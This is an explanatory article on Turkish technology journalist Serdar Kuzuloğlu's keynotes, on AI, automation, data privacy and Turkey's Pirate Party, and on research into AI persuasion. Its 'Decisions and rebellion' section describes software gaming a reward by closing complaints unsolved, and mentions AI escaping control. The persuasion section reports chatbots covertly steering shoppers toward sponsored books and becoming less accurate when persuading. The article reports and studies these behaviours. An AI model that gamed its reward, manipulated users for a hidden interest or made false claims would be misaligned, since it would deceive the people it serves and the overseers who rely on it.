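# Serdar Kuzuloğlu's talks and broadcasts on technology and society

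## Who Kuzuloğlu is and where he speaks

M. Serdar Kuzuloğlu is a Turkish technology journalist, broadcaster and public speaker. He has worked in the press since 1995, has presented technology programmes on radio and television, and offers companies talks on subjects from artificial intelligence to tourism. Most of his work is for people who use technology but do not build it.

The fullest account of Kuzuloğlu's career is *M. Serdar Kuzuloglu*, the page on which Speaker Agency, a Turkish booking agency, sells his talks. It has a biography and synopses of eleven keynotes, which list the subjects and questions of each talk. The page is a decent guide to his interests and customers, but it has no transcripts of his talks, which limits what it can show about his views.

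### Newspapers and the early web

Kuzuloğlu started in 1995 on the founding team of Posta, a daily newspaper, and edited its science and technology page until 1996. In 1997 he became technology editor of Radikal, a liberal Istanbul daily owned by Aydın Doğan's media group. Radikal sold few copies (about 25,000 in July 2013) but was much more influential than that suggests, largely because of its columnists. Speaker Agency says he was on Radikal's founding team too, but the paper first appeared on 13 October 1996, so either he joined some months after the launch or the agency has the year slightly wrong.

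At Radikal he produced a page only about the internet. The agency describes this as a first, but its English leaves it unclear whether it means a first for the paper or for the Turkish press. In 1998 the page, "Sanal Alem" (roughly "virtual world"), became a separate supplement. He also wrote for computer magazines, including PC Magazine, PC World and Computerworld, whose readers already knew how to use computers. Radikal's readers mostly bought the paper for its politics and culture, and in 1998 many of them probably had no internet connection at home. His work since then has been explaining the subject to people like them.

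He has built digital services as well as written about them. He set up and directed the websites of the newspapers Radikal, Fanatik and Finansal Forum. In 2007 he was director of new generation services at Doğan TV Holding, where he digitised programmes and developed interactive services for the company's channels and radio stations, including Kanal D and Star. In 2008 he founded MYK Medya, a content agency with websites such as Televidyon.com, and in August 2009 he launched Turkey's Pirate Party movement. He has also advised companies on digital strategy. This experience gives him first-hand knowledge of how media businesses moved online. It qualifies him less well for the talks he offers on surgical robots or livestock, where he relies, as any journalist does, on specialists' findings.

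### Radio, television and the stage

Kuzuloğlu presented the radio programme Radyo Kozmos on Radio 92.3 in 2002 and was still presenting it in 2004. In 2005 the Informatics Association of Turkey named it the best technology radio programme. Speaker Agency also calls it the first Turkish podcast. The word "podcast" dates only from 2004, so the programme must have begun as ordinary radio and become a podcast later. The agency doesn't say when the first downloadable episode appeared, so there is no way to tell whether it came before other early Turkish podcasts.

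On television he presented Technosohbet ("techno-chat") on Technology Channel in 2004 and Bilişime Yön Verenler ("those who steer information technology") on Business Channel in 2007. Both were specialist channels for viewers who sought out the subject. Sosyal Medya ("social media") was on TRT, the state broadcaster, where it could reach a more general audience. Speaker Agency describes it as Turkey's longest-running programme about social media. That may well be true, but the field was young and probably had few programmes, and the agency gives neither a starting year nor a number of episodes.

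The agency's biography is too old to show whether Sosyal Medya is still on the air. In it, Kuzuloğlu "currently" writes a weekly column for Radikal, which stopped printing on 21 June 2014, continued as a website and closed in March 2016. The last dated event in the biography is the launch of the Pirate Party movement in August 2009. The text therefore dates from between August 2009 and March 2016, and the agency has not updated it. Everything else the biography puts in the present tense, including the consulting and the television programme, may also be out of date.

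| Year | Programme | Broadcaster | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002, still running in 2004 | Radyo Kozmos | Radio 92.3 (in 2002) | Technology |
| 2004 | Technosohbet | Technology Channel | Technology |
| 2007 | Bilişime Yön Verenler | Business Channel | Leading figures in information technology |
| Some time between 2009 and 2016 | Sosyal Medya | TRT | Social media |

The subjects of the two programmes from 2004 and 2007 are inferences from their titles.

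The table lists no TEDx talk. Speaker Agency singles out TEDx among the conferences at which Kuzuloğlu speaks, but names no event, title or year. TEDx events are local gatherings that use the TED conference format under licence. TEDxSMU's *About TEDx, x = independently organized event* explains that TED supplies rules and general guidance, while local people organise the event. The programme mixes live speakers with videos of TED talks, which last 18 minutes or less. An invitation to speak at a TEDx event therefore reflects the local organisers' judgement of a speaker, not TED's.

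His teaching is slightly better documented. He co-founded the New Media Certificate Program at Kadir Has University in Istanbul. The agency also says he teaches at many other universities, but it does not name them.

The audience for a paid keynote hears the talk because an employer or a conference organiser picked it from a list, whereas a radio listener can switch off and a student has usually signed up for the course. On its page, the agency addresses the people who make that choice, promising that Kuzuloğlu is "ready to inspire your teams" and inviting them to book him.

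### The keynote catalogue

Four of the eleven talks would suit almost any employer. "Artificial Intelligence" begins with the history of the subject and of algorithms (fixed series of steps by which a computer turns data into a result or decision), then moves on to work and expertise. "Industry 4.0 and Automation", named after a label for manufacturing run by connected machines, sensors and software, covers subjects including universal basic income, a regular payment to every person whether or not they work. "Cybersecurity" goes from historical cases of stolen information to ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data and demands payment. "New World, New Consumer, New Company" is about marketing and organisation, specifically what customers who live online expect and why many firms have not caught up. This is closely related to personalised persuasion, which uses data about a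 person to tailor messages to them.

The other seven each cover a single industry or area of life: retail, cars, health, finance, the home and the city, food, and travel. In most of them, a technology company enters from outside and changes how the industry works. For retailers the newcomer is Amazon, and for hotels it is Airbnb. Carmakers face Apple and Google as owners of the software platforms vehicles will run on, while banks face a future in which every large technology company has a banking licence and billions of registered customers. The health outline describes technology firms becoming health companies and health companies becoming technology firms. Speaker Agency doesn't state this shared theme outright, but it is the closest thing the catalogue has to a thesis. Parts of the catalogue are out of date. Apple, for instance, gave up its project to build a car in 2024, although it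 still supplies software for dashboards.

Many of the outlines introduce history early. The retail talk covers where shops came from before where they are going, and the talk on cars begins with the vehicles of the 1800s and how the results differed from what their inventors intended. The outline of the talk on artificial intelligence dates the debate back to ancient Greece. This habit is useful because it makes the speaker say exactly what is new, though it can also make a change look more familiar than it is.

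Marketing comes up nearly as often. The outline on industrial automation has an item on customers and sales, the one on cars covers dealers and brand management, and even the health talk ends with pharmacy sales and communication. Marketing and sales departments may therefore be the ones that tend to book him.

Some of the outlines contain the beginnings of an argument. According to the health outline, medicine recognises almost 15,000 diseases and a growing population brings more patients, but a doctor's hours and physical capacity do not grow. This leads to the question of whether software could become an indispensable assistant to doctors and surgeons. But the argument assumes a fixed number of doctors. A country can also train more of them, or give more of the work to nurses and pharmacists, and how much software it needs depends on how far it does so. The outline also leaves open whether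 digital health is good for health at all, and whether 3D printing in medicine is a new era or an overblown trend.

The talk on food is more assertive. According to its outline, livestock farming takes up most water resources and arable land, and plant-based substitutes that taste exactly like meat have already been achieved for beef, chicken, pork and fish. It gives no source for either claim, and the second is subjective. It then covers meat grown from animals' stem cells, vertical farms and soilless growing. It also raises a question that none of the start-ups it mentions would settle, about the balance between people who eat only to survive and people who eat for pleasure.

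The clearest example in the outline of a question with an answer is about finance. The question is whether banking without branches or insurance without agents is possible. The answer given is "No", followed by a question about where the middle form lies. Taken literally, that answer is hard to defend, because banks with no branches already operate in many countries. It makes more sense as a claim that, across the whole industry, some customers and some decisions will still need face-to-face contact, and perhaps Kuzuloğlu argues it that way on stage. On cryptocurrencies, the outline contains only the sceptical word "really?", with no reasons.

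Those are exceptions, and most items in the catalogue are questions or bare topics. This is because a synopsis has to make a manager want to hear the talk, and a manager who could read the conclusions beforehand would have less need to book it. The synopses have no byline, and the wording may be Kuzuloğlu's or the agency's, so a phrase in one is weaker evidence of his opinion than the same phrase in one of his columns. Many of those columns are now hard to find because Radikal's website, including its archive, went offline in July 2022.

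Parts of the catalogue are clearly newer than the biography above it. The outline on automation opens with the coronavirus and the year 2020, at least four years after Radikal closed, and its English is much more fluent than the biography's. The tourism outline does not mention the pandemic, which is odd if it dates from 2020 or soon after. It may be older, or it may date from after travel had recovered. The outline on artificial intelligence names no product or model that would help to date it. Speaker Agency's *M. Serdar Kuzuloglu* also exists in a shorter version, with the same biography and ten keynote titles but no outlines. It omits the talk "New World, New Consumer, New Company". The shorter list begins with Industry 4.0 and the longer one with artificial intelligence. If the shorter page is older, that would fit a change in what companies were asking for.

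## Artificial intelligence, jobs and who makes decisions

Two of Kuzuloğlu's keynotes are about how machines affect work. "Artificial Intelligence" covers thinking and deciding, while "Industry 4.0 and Automation" mostly covers making and moving goods. No recording of either talk is readily available, but Speaker Agency's outlines show how he frames the problems well enough to test many of the assumptions.

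### The fear of a cleverer being

The talk on artificial intelligence opens with reassurance. Its outline traces the debate back to ancient Greece and describes the fear of "a higher being smarter than humans" as nothing new.

It is easy to show that the idea is old. *Antik Efsanelerden Üretken Yapay Zekâya* (2025), a Turkish article whose title means "from ancient legends to generative artificial intelligence", traces it to Greek legend, old Chinese and Turkic inscriptions, and folk tales. But the article treats it as humanity's oldest dream rather than a fear. Aristotle was not worried either. Karaca (2022), in *Teknolojinin İlerici Potansiyeli ve Emeğin Dönüşümü*, a Turkish article on automation and labour, begins with his remark that nobody would need slaves or workers if looms could run by themselves, like the statues of Daedalus. Aristotle was thinking about labour, and fear of a machine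 that outthinks people is easier to find in the last two centuries. Examples include Samuel Butler's essay "Darwin among the Machines" (1863) and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", in which manufactured workers rise up and wipe out almost everyone.

The fear's age matters a little, because it makes the fear sound like a false alarm. It could equally be an early warning, since no previous generation had the machine in question. The outline quickly turns to what makes today different, which is that algorithms now do many things human intelligence cannot handle, and intelligence is becoming "this big, this plentiful and this cheap".

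Price and quantity are the important part of that. Pocket calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for half a century without causing a crisis. But once a company has spent a fortune training a large model, it can run another copy for the price of the computing, whereas another human expert takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. Scarce skills stop being scarce, and people who made a living from that scarcity have a problem. The talk's main question is therefore what all these people will do for work.

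AI's effect on jobs depends on whether the machine helps the worker or does the whole job. An October 2021 article in Bilim ve Teknik, the popular-science magazine of Turkey's state research council, explains the difference. A tool that cuts an hour's work to ten minutes complements the worker, but it also replaces some labour because the same output now takes a sixth of the time. In full substitution, the machine does the job from start to finish without the worker. The article presents this as the frightening case because people outside production also lose their claim to a share of what it yields.

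### "Useless people" and better experts

The outline presents the future in pairs of opposing outcomes. Either a golden age of creativity begins or the nightmare of "useless people" comes true, and AI either adds superpowers to today's expertise or replaces the experts. A question about the shades between black and white follows the pair about experts, so Kuzuloğlu probably doesn't take the pairs literally.

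"Useless people" is close to "useless class", a phrase used by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. The outline has the words in quotation marks, which suggests that they were already in circulation, but nothing in it ties them to Harari. His term is more specific. In *Homo Deus* (2016), it means people who are unemployable because machines do better at anything an employer would pay for. He concludes that states valued ordinary people partly because they needed workers and soldiers, and would value them less once they needed neither. Kuzuloğlu may draw a similar conclusion on stage, as his next item is whether nationalism, social class and citizenship could be redefined. A decent objection to Harari is that pensioners produce little for the market but keep their pensions because they vote.

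Creativity and uselessness can also coexist. An illustrator can have better tools than ever and fewer paying clients. Forecasts of the effect on jobs are compatible with both. Çılğın (2025), in *Dialectical Analysis of Problems Created by Technological Developments in the Labour Market*, cites a 2023 study in which the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that the changes to people's work from AI and automation were equivalent to about 300 million full-time jobs. About two-thirds of the more than 900 American occupations in the study were exposed to AI and automation.

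According to the same study, most jobs are only partly open to automation, so an exposed job may still survive. The bank also expected AI to raise world output by about 7%. These forecasts don't help an illustrator who has already lost clients, but they fall far short of predicting a useless class. Çılğın adds an estimate that automation will replace the entire workforce once AI has fully entered working life. He gives no date, so the estimate is hard to test.

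The evidence on experts falls somewhere between the outline's two outcomes. Çılğın cites a productivity gain of 34% among less skilled call-centre workers who used AI. The figure comes from research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who found little gain among the most experienced staff. The experts kept their jobs, but their knowledge became less special, which may in time affect what they can earn. The effect could easily be different in surgery or law, where somebody has to notice when the AI is wrong.

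### Automation, from the factory to the office

According to the outline of the automation talk, the pandemic best summed up terms such as "dark factories", meaning plants with so few people that the lights can stay off. It showed that trade depends on uninterrupted supply and delivery, and robots don't catch viruses. This argument is fair but incomplete, because automated plants still need parts from suppliers. In 2021 carmakers, whose plants are among the most automated anywhere, had to halt production because they could not get chips.

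The talk then turns to whether goods and services exist to create jobs or to sustain life. If they exist to sustain life, a machine that makes the same amount of bread with half the bakers is a gain. Farming is a precedent. As Karaca notes, it employs less than 5% of workers in every developed country and less than 2% in the United States, and hardly anyone wants the lost farm jobs back.

Most people rely on a job for their living. Karaca retells a popular anecdote in which Henry Ford shows the union leader Walter Reuther some new robots and asks how he will get them to pay union dues. Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy cars. Even if production exists to sustain life, wages determine how much of it each person gets, so a society that needs fewer workers needs another way to distribute what it produces.

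The section of the outline headed "Stains on the white collar" is about office workers. Karaca uses history to explain well why automating their work would be new. Earlier industrial revolutions needed managers to organise production and distribution, and those jobs became the foundation of the middle class. Software can now do some of the organising. Office work is also easier to automate than manual work in one respect, because much of it is already text and numbers on a screen and doesn't require a robot.

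Karaca's examples include searching case files, drafting contracts and reading medical scans. He also mentions Ross, a "robot lawyer" that did legal research, but the company behind it had closed in early 2021, after a publisher sued it. Forecasts of automation tend to predict change too early, partly because a business can fail even when its technology works. In Karaca's version of the best-known forecast, from 2013, machines will take over 47% of American jobs in the near future. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who made the forecast, were more careful. They estimated how many jobs were at high risk of becoming automatable, perhaps within a decade or two.

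The outline ends with warehouses, restaurants and hotels. Karaca writes that robots in Amazon's warehouses carry the shelves to a person who does the packing, and that this cut costs by 20%. These robots help workers more than they replace them. Karaca also reports that machines are expected to take over nearly all fast-food work in the short or medium term. Four years later, people still do most fast-food cooking.

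### Why cheap labour may stop mattering

The talk also covers where companies manufacture. Western companies moved production east for cheap labour, and according to the outline they are now cutting costs through automation and bringing manufacturing closer to home.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company can have a kettle made abroad for 7 in labour and shipping, while making it by hand at home would cost 12. It produces abroad and saves 5. Then it finds machines that cut the cost at home to 6, including the machines and the few people who run them. Producing at home is now cheaper by 1, even though wages have not changed in either country. Low wages abroad no longer attract the company because making the kettle at home now takes so little labour.

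But the factory abroad can buy the same machines. If it gets its own cost down to 5, including shipping, the work stays there. This is quite realistic, since robots replaced 60,000 workers at the electronics manufacturer Foxconn in China in 2016 alone, according to Karaca. The outline also mentions micro-factories, small automated plants near the customer. Adidas tried one in Germany and one in the United States, but closed both by mid-2020 and took the technology to its suppliers in Asia.

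Production that returns home brings few jobs with it, even if politicians who promise that automation will bring factories back are right. Karaca gives the example of a Philips factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands, where 128 robots assemble shavers. It needs a tenth as many workers per shift as the company's plant in China.

Turkey could gain or lose as companies move production out of Asia. It sells manufactured goods to Europe, with lower wages than Germany and shorter delivery times than China. Companies that leave Asia might choose Turkey because it is close, or they might automate at home instead. The outline is about "Western markets" and "the East", and does not place Turkey in either.

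### Basic income or shorter hours

The talk presents universal basic income as one possible way of sharing things out without wages. In the outline, automation lowers prices, a regular payment gives everyone something to spend, and the combination might produce a new way of life. The talk on artificial intelligence raises a related question, whether work done only to earn money could end.

The combination makes some sense, since a fixed payment buys more when goods are cheap. However, robots lower the price of kettles much faster than they lower rents or the price of nursing care, and poor households spend a lot on rent. The cost is a bigger problem. Paying everyone a quarter of average output per person would cost a quarter of national output, roughly what the Turkish state collects in all taxes. Supporters can reply that some of the money would replace existing benefits, and that a highly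 automated economy would have far more output to tax. But that extra output would help only once the automation has happened, and only if the state manages to tax whoever owns the machines.

Karaca criticises basic income and argues for shorter working hours. He considers it naively optimistic to expect work to vanish, because this view ignores how people develop as independent individuals and take an active part in production. He traces the case for shorter hours to John Maynard Keynes, whom he presents as predicting that technology would cause permanent unemployment. Keynes in fact called such unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment", though he did expect a much shorter working week.

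The historical record mostly supports Karaca. According to the figures he cites, labour productivity rose 15-fold in the United States and 18-fold in Europe between 1870 and 1998. Work did not disappear, but hours per worker in rich countries fell by about half, and people took the rest of the gain as more and better things.

The difficulty is who pays for shorter hours. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people each work 40 hours a week and a machine cuts the labour needed by a fifth. The company can dismiss two of them or keep all ten on 32 hours. If weekly pay stays the same, hourly pay has to rise by a quarter, and the company saves nothing on wages to offset the price of the machine. Few companies will do this voluntarily while their competitors don't, so it would probably take a law or a strong union. Karaca knows that the demand is political, and he makes it partly to keep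 an alternative to capitalism on the agenda, though shorter hours can also appeal to people who don't share that aim.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to Turkey. *Artificial intelligence and the transformation of employment in Türkiye*, a thesis in Marmara University's online archive, says there is very little empirical sociological research on the subject. There is more work on scenarios, such as Aktuğ's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Working Life in Türkiye* (2025), which also gives policy advice. The summary in the Turkish version, İNGEV's *Türkiye'de Yapay Zekâ ve Çalışma Hayatının Geleceği* (2025), argues that the country's starting conditions will determine its path. These include a large young population, skills that don't match the vacancies, widespread informal work and companies that have digitised little.

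Slow digitisation may protect some workers from automation for a while, because a workshop that keeps its orders in a notebook has little data for software to use. It offers less protection against automated competitors abroad, and informal workers who lose their jobs have no unemployment insurance.

Çılğın is more pessimistic, arguing that AI and robots are already causing rapidly growing unemployment and that no new jobs have appeared for the people they displaced. Yet he also lists occupations with growing demand, such as software developers, data specialists and renewable-energy engineers. Perhaps he means that a displaced machine operator will not get those jobs, which is a good point but a narrower one. His article is a literature review, and the search terms he lists include "AI and unemployment" and "the harms of AI" but no equivalents for new jobs or benefits, so the search will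 mostly find work on job losses and other harms.

### Decisions and rebellion

In the talk on artificial intelligence, under an item titled "Moral transformation", Kuzuloğlu asks whether a world is possible in which "our reference points and decision centres are no longer human", and whether such a world makes sense.

Machines already make some decisions. Çılğın mentions algorithms that trade shares on their own and others that determine which news to publish. Harari expects this to go much further. In a talk reported by the trade magazine Marketing Türkiye, he raised the possibility that humans will become a minority among decision-makers, because people can produce more artificial ones than there are humans. Being outnumbered would not necessarily mean losing control. A stock exchange may have far more algorithms than traders, but people write its rules and can suspend trading.

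People have rarely relied on purely human reference points. For much of history they looked to scripture or custom, and many now look to market prices. A machine would be unusual mainly because it answers questions and the company that owns it can change the answers overnight.

Whether this makes sense depends on the decision. A bank's software may well predict defaults better and more consistently than a loan officer, who has moods and prejudices. But a rejected applicant still needs a reason and someone who can reverse the decision. Someone also has to choose how many good customers the bank should turn away to avoid one bad one, because prediction doesn't settle that. Leaving this to the software is still a choice by the bank, made with less thought.

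The outline's other question about control is whether machines will keep serving us as they have so far or will soon rebel. Rebellion is the popular image, and roughly the plot of Čapek's play. The outline does not mention alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, though Kuzuloğlu may discuss it on stage. The omission matters because a badly aligned system can cause harm without rebelling. If a company rewards its software for closing complaints, the software may learn to close them without solving the customers' problems, even though it is still serving the company in a sense. Çılğın also focuses on the more dramatic scenario, in which an AI that writes its own code may become cleverer than people in about five years and get out of control.

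## Personal data, surveillance and influence

Software that makes decisions about people needs data about them, and several of Kuzuloğlu's keynotes deal with where that data comes from and who wants it. The dangers he describes in them are mostly theft and extortion. His best-documented political views, however, concern the state's attempts to control the internet.

### Where the data comes from

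The outlines on Speaker Agency's page describe almost anything with a chip in it as a source of data. The talk on smart homes and cities starts with sensors in car tyres and wristwatches and moves on to smart speakers and light bulbs. "Cybersecurity" adds televisions, cars and social networks. In the health talk, phones and wearable devices measure the body. The finance talk covers how customers live, spend and pay.

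Each talk also includes a benefit that people get in return. The smart home offers comfort and lower bills. Digital health offers remote monitoring and personalised drugs, and perhaps some care for people who now have none. Banks and insurers can offer easier payments and better service. The cybersecurity talk covers how to protect against an attack.

The same record can help or harm the person it describes. Suppose a watch detects an irregular heartbeat and sends the reading to an app. A doctor could use the reading to prevent a stroke. An insurer could use it to raise the wearer's premium, and a pharmacy chain could use it to target advertisements. A gang that breaks into a hospital's computers can lock the record and demand money to unlock it.

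A technology company with a banking licence could combine people's searches with their purchases, and would know more about them than most banks do. The finance outline treats such newcomers as a problem for existing banks, which makes sense for a talk that banks pay for, but it leaves out the customers whose data would be combined.

### Spies and extortionists

The cybersecurity talk starts from the correct idea that protecting information is older than computers. Julius Caesar wrote confidential messages in a cipher that moved each letter three places along the alphabet. In 1943 and 1944, Elyesa Bazna, valet to the British ambassador in Ankara, photographed secret papers and sold the pictures to Germany. A better cipher would not have stopped him, because he had access to the readable copies. Many break-ins still happen through a person who has access or gives away a password.

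The outline then calls states "the biggest hacker" and ransomware "the biggest threat of all". These claims are compatible, since one is about who attacks and the other about how, and they sometimes overlap. For example, the American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

Whether the claims are right depends on whether threats are ranked by number or by impact. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reviewed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025 in its 2025 threat report. About 77% were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic, and most of those came from political activists. Neither states nor ransomware gangs therefore rank first by number. But denial-of-service attacks rarely do lasting damage, and ENISA ranked ransomware as the threat with the greatest impact in the EU. That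 supports Kuzuloğlu's claim fairly well, at least for Europe.

Ransomware attackers usually get in with a stolen password or through a software flaw, copy the files and then encrypt them. A company with good backups can restore its files, but the attackers can still threaten to publish the copies. A hospital is in a worse position than most because it can't close for two weeks while it recovers.

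The claim about states is harder to test because successful spying goes undetected and so isn't counted. State hackers have the resources. The outline lists cryptocurrencies among their targets, and in February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. Few criminal gangs have stolen on that scale. Still, an ordinary company is probably more likely to be attacked by criminals than by a foreign intelligence service, unless it works in defence or bids for large public contracts.

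### The Pirate Party

Kuzuloğlu took a political interest in these subjects before he gave keynotes on them. Pirate parties began in Sweden in 2006, amid a fight over file sharing. According to Kavoğlu's *Teknolojik Değişimin Siyasal Alana Yansımaları*, a Turkish study of the Swedish party, it opposed laws against file sharing, the patent system and practices that disregard the privacy of personal data. It had no policy on schools or hospitals. It won 0.63% of the vote in the Swedish election of 2006 and 7.13% in the European election of June 2009.

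Copyright affects privacy because enforcing it online requires somebody to watch what people download. The pirates thought protecting record companies did not justify this, and wanted people to share culture and knowledge freely. Musicians and writers could fairly reply that they also need to earn a living. In *From File Sharing to Free Culture*, Jääsaari and Hildén (2015) examined party programmes in five European countries and described the difficulty of combining digital rights, free expression, privacy and access while adapting to local politics.

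On 30 June 2009, about three weeks after the European election, Kuzuloğlu announced on his blog that a Turkish party was coming. He launched the movement with İsmail Hakkı Polat on 26 August, after they had asked the Swedish party for advice. Turkey was blocking YouTube at the time, which gave supporters an obvious local grievance. Nearly 3,000 people had contacted the movement by the end of the year.

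It collapsed in 2010 because of infighting and the demands of Turkish party law. It would also have struggled to win votes. In April 2010 Kavoğlu surveyed 100 accounting students at a vocational school in Lüleburgaz, in north-western Turkey. Most liked the Pirate Party's ideas, but most of those who did would still not have voted for such a party. Kavoğlu warns against generalising from so small a group. Also, only 30% of Turkish households had an internet connection in 2009, and a party needed 10% of the national vote to enter parliament, compared with 4% in Sweden.

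Other activists revived the movement in 2013, but it never became a registered party and went quiet again after 2015. A third group formed in 2021. In *Membership Application of New PPTR*, a post to the international federation of pirate parties, the group offers to replace the "old and inactive" Turkish organisation and says it is not yet registered.

### "This is not a competition you can win"

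Kuzuloğlu set out his views on the state and the internet most fully in an interview with Hürriyet Daily News, *A war against the Internet ‘is one the state cannot win’*. The interview is undated but probably from March 2014, shortly before Turkey blocked Twitter. He places the Gezi Park protests of 2013 in "last summer" and mentions Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's March 2014 threat to close Facebook, but he does not mention the Twitter block.

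Kuzuloğlu said he could understand why the state would not leave the internet alone. The state had always tended to control and monitor, he said, but the internet crosses borders and puts the tools in people's hands. His best evidence was that YouTube had remained among Turkey's five most visited sites while the state was blocking it. He also said that China had 40,000 officials working on censorship and admitted that it had not succeeded.

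He also argued, less convincingly, that the internet always has a back door because it was invented to keep the United States running after a nuclear strike. Its forerunner, ARPANET, was mainly a way for researchers to share computers, although the nuclear story is popular. Even a network that could survive a nuclear strike might not withstand government control, because a government can give orders to the companies that connect people.

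The YouTube example shows that a block with an easy workaround fails, but not that the state is "helpless", as Kuzuloğlu put it, because a government can also prosecute users. According to an article on the Turkish site Daktilo1984, which cites sources up to 2022, internet freedom in Turkey declined sharply, thousands of users faced criminal charges, and blocking, censorship and self-censorship made what people could find online less diverse. Someone who can reach a banned site but is afraid to post on it has lost a good deal of freedom. Kuzuloğlu did see the economic damage. He complained of sanctions imposed without court proceedings and said that friends were moving their internet businesses abroad.

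The interview discusses blocking much more than privacy. Kuzuloğlu said the state should stop trying to block audio recordings then circulating online and instead prevent what they had exposed. The recordings seemed to come from tapped phones and pointed to corruption in the government. He put the public's right to know first, as many journalists would, though a strict defender of privacy might also have objected to the tapping.

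### Can people cope with AI persuasion?

In his talk on artificial intelligence, Kuzuloğlu asks whether the human mind is equipped to cope with AI-driven communication and marketing. The outline doesn't include an answer, but researchers have since tested parts of the question, including whether personal data makes an AI more persuasive, as is commonly feared.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate. When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between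 two people without them, which means GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Human debaters were not measurably more persuasive when they had the same facts.

In the *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), the difference between GPT-4 with the personal data and GPT-4 without it is no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07). The original paper concluded that the data made the difference, but it contained a calculation error. The data may still have helped, but the experiment was too small to settle this, with about 150 debates for each kind of opponent.

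*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had far more participants. The researchers had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, and measured agreement on a 100-point scale. In the simplest form of personalisation, the model saw the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. In more elaborate versions, the researchers also trained models on details such as age and party. Personalisation increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and no method increased it by more than one point.

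Facts, or what looked like facts, mattered more. Telling a model to use information in its arguments moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be persuasive. But accuracy fell, from 78% to 62% of claims for one version of GPT-4o. The false claims were apparently a side effect, since telling another model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

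After the correction, the two experiments disagree much less about personal data. Salvi and colleagues found a large advantage over human debaters but could not show that it came from the data, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured the data's effect separately and found it tiny. Larger effects remain possible elsewhere. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages fitted to people's personality or values can work better than generic ones, though other large studies found little benefit. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests results may conflict because researchers use personalisation in different ways. Neither of the 2025 experiments used heart rates, locations or years of purchases, the kinds of data that the devices in Kuzuloğlu's talks collect.

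Later work suggests that speed is a bigger problem for the human mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) pitted AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since been coached. In everyday life, many people would walk away from such a conversation.

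The closest test of marketing is a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers secretly marked a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from it.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
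| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, so the labels may have had no effect. Fewer than a quarter of readers who used the unlabelled persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. But readers in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. Choosing an e-book is also a low-stakes decision, and people might resist more when choosing a mortgage.

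The answer to Kuzuloğlu's question is therefore probably "not very well", at least when people ask for advice from a chatbot that serves a hidden interest. Such a chatbot can influence people without a secret file on them. Keeping personal data private would not have protected the readers in the shopping experiment, because the company controlled the chatbot that advised them.

### What the law covers

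Turkey had no general data protection law when Kuzuloğlu gave his interview. Law No. 6698 appeared in the official gazette on 7 April 2016. It requires a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data, and gives people the right to see what an organisation holds about them and to have errors corrected. They can also object to a harmful result that comes solely from automated analysis, such as a loan rejection by a bank's software. Amendments in 2024 rewrote the rules on sensitive data, such as health records, and on sending data abroad.

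The law is better suited to regulating companies than "the biggest hacker". It exempts intelligence and public-security work by authorised state bodies, so it does little about the monitoring Kuzuloğlu complained of. It also has an economic purpose. In TBMM (2019), the minutes of a Turkish parliamentary session, a speaker says the data protection authority's task includes supporting the competitiveness of companies and public bodies in a data-based economy.

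Leaks have continued despite the law. In May 2025 the opposition MP Sezgin Tanrıkulu asked the justice minister in writing how many breaches Turkish institutions had suffered in five years, saying that reports of leaked and misused personal data had increased (Tanrıkulu, 2025). In a paper for the Istanbul Bar, *Yapay Zekâ Araçlarının Gözetim (Surveillance) Amaçlı Kullanımı ve Mahremiyet Hakkının İhlali*, Vural Açanal (2026) argues that the question of whether surveillance violates privacy now extends beyond the state and the police. People who buy smart speakers, for example, install the microphones voluntarily.

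A parliamentary commission began examining AI's benefits, risks and legal framework in January 2025. TBMM's *İstanbul Çalışma Ziyareti Tutanakları* (2025), the minutes of the commission's visit to two Istanbul universities that February, show that it had already heard from the data protection authority. But in his opening remarks the chairman, Fatih Dönmez, spoke more about whether Turkey could build its own AI industry, and a university rector pressed for a Turkish language model. It is unclear whether Kuzuloğlu ever addressed the commission.

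In the 2014 interview, he mainly proposed rules for the state. He wanted the state to encourage the internet economy instead of burdening it with high taxes and constantly changing laws, and he regretted that Turkey did not yet treat internet access as a public duty, as he said Estonia did. The keynotes emphasize what people and companies can do for themselves. The cybersecurity outline covers their responsibilities and how to protect against ransomware, and none of the outlines proposes a limit on what data companies may collect.

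This is perhaps unsurprising, since companies are the customers. He also offers them advice on reaching online consumers, which requires a lot of data about those consumers.
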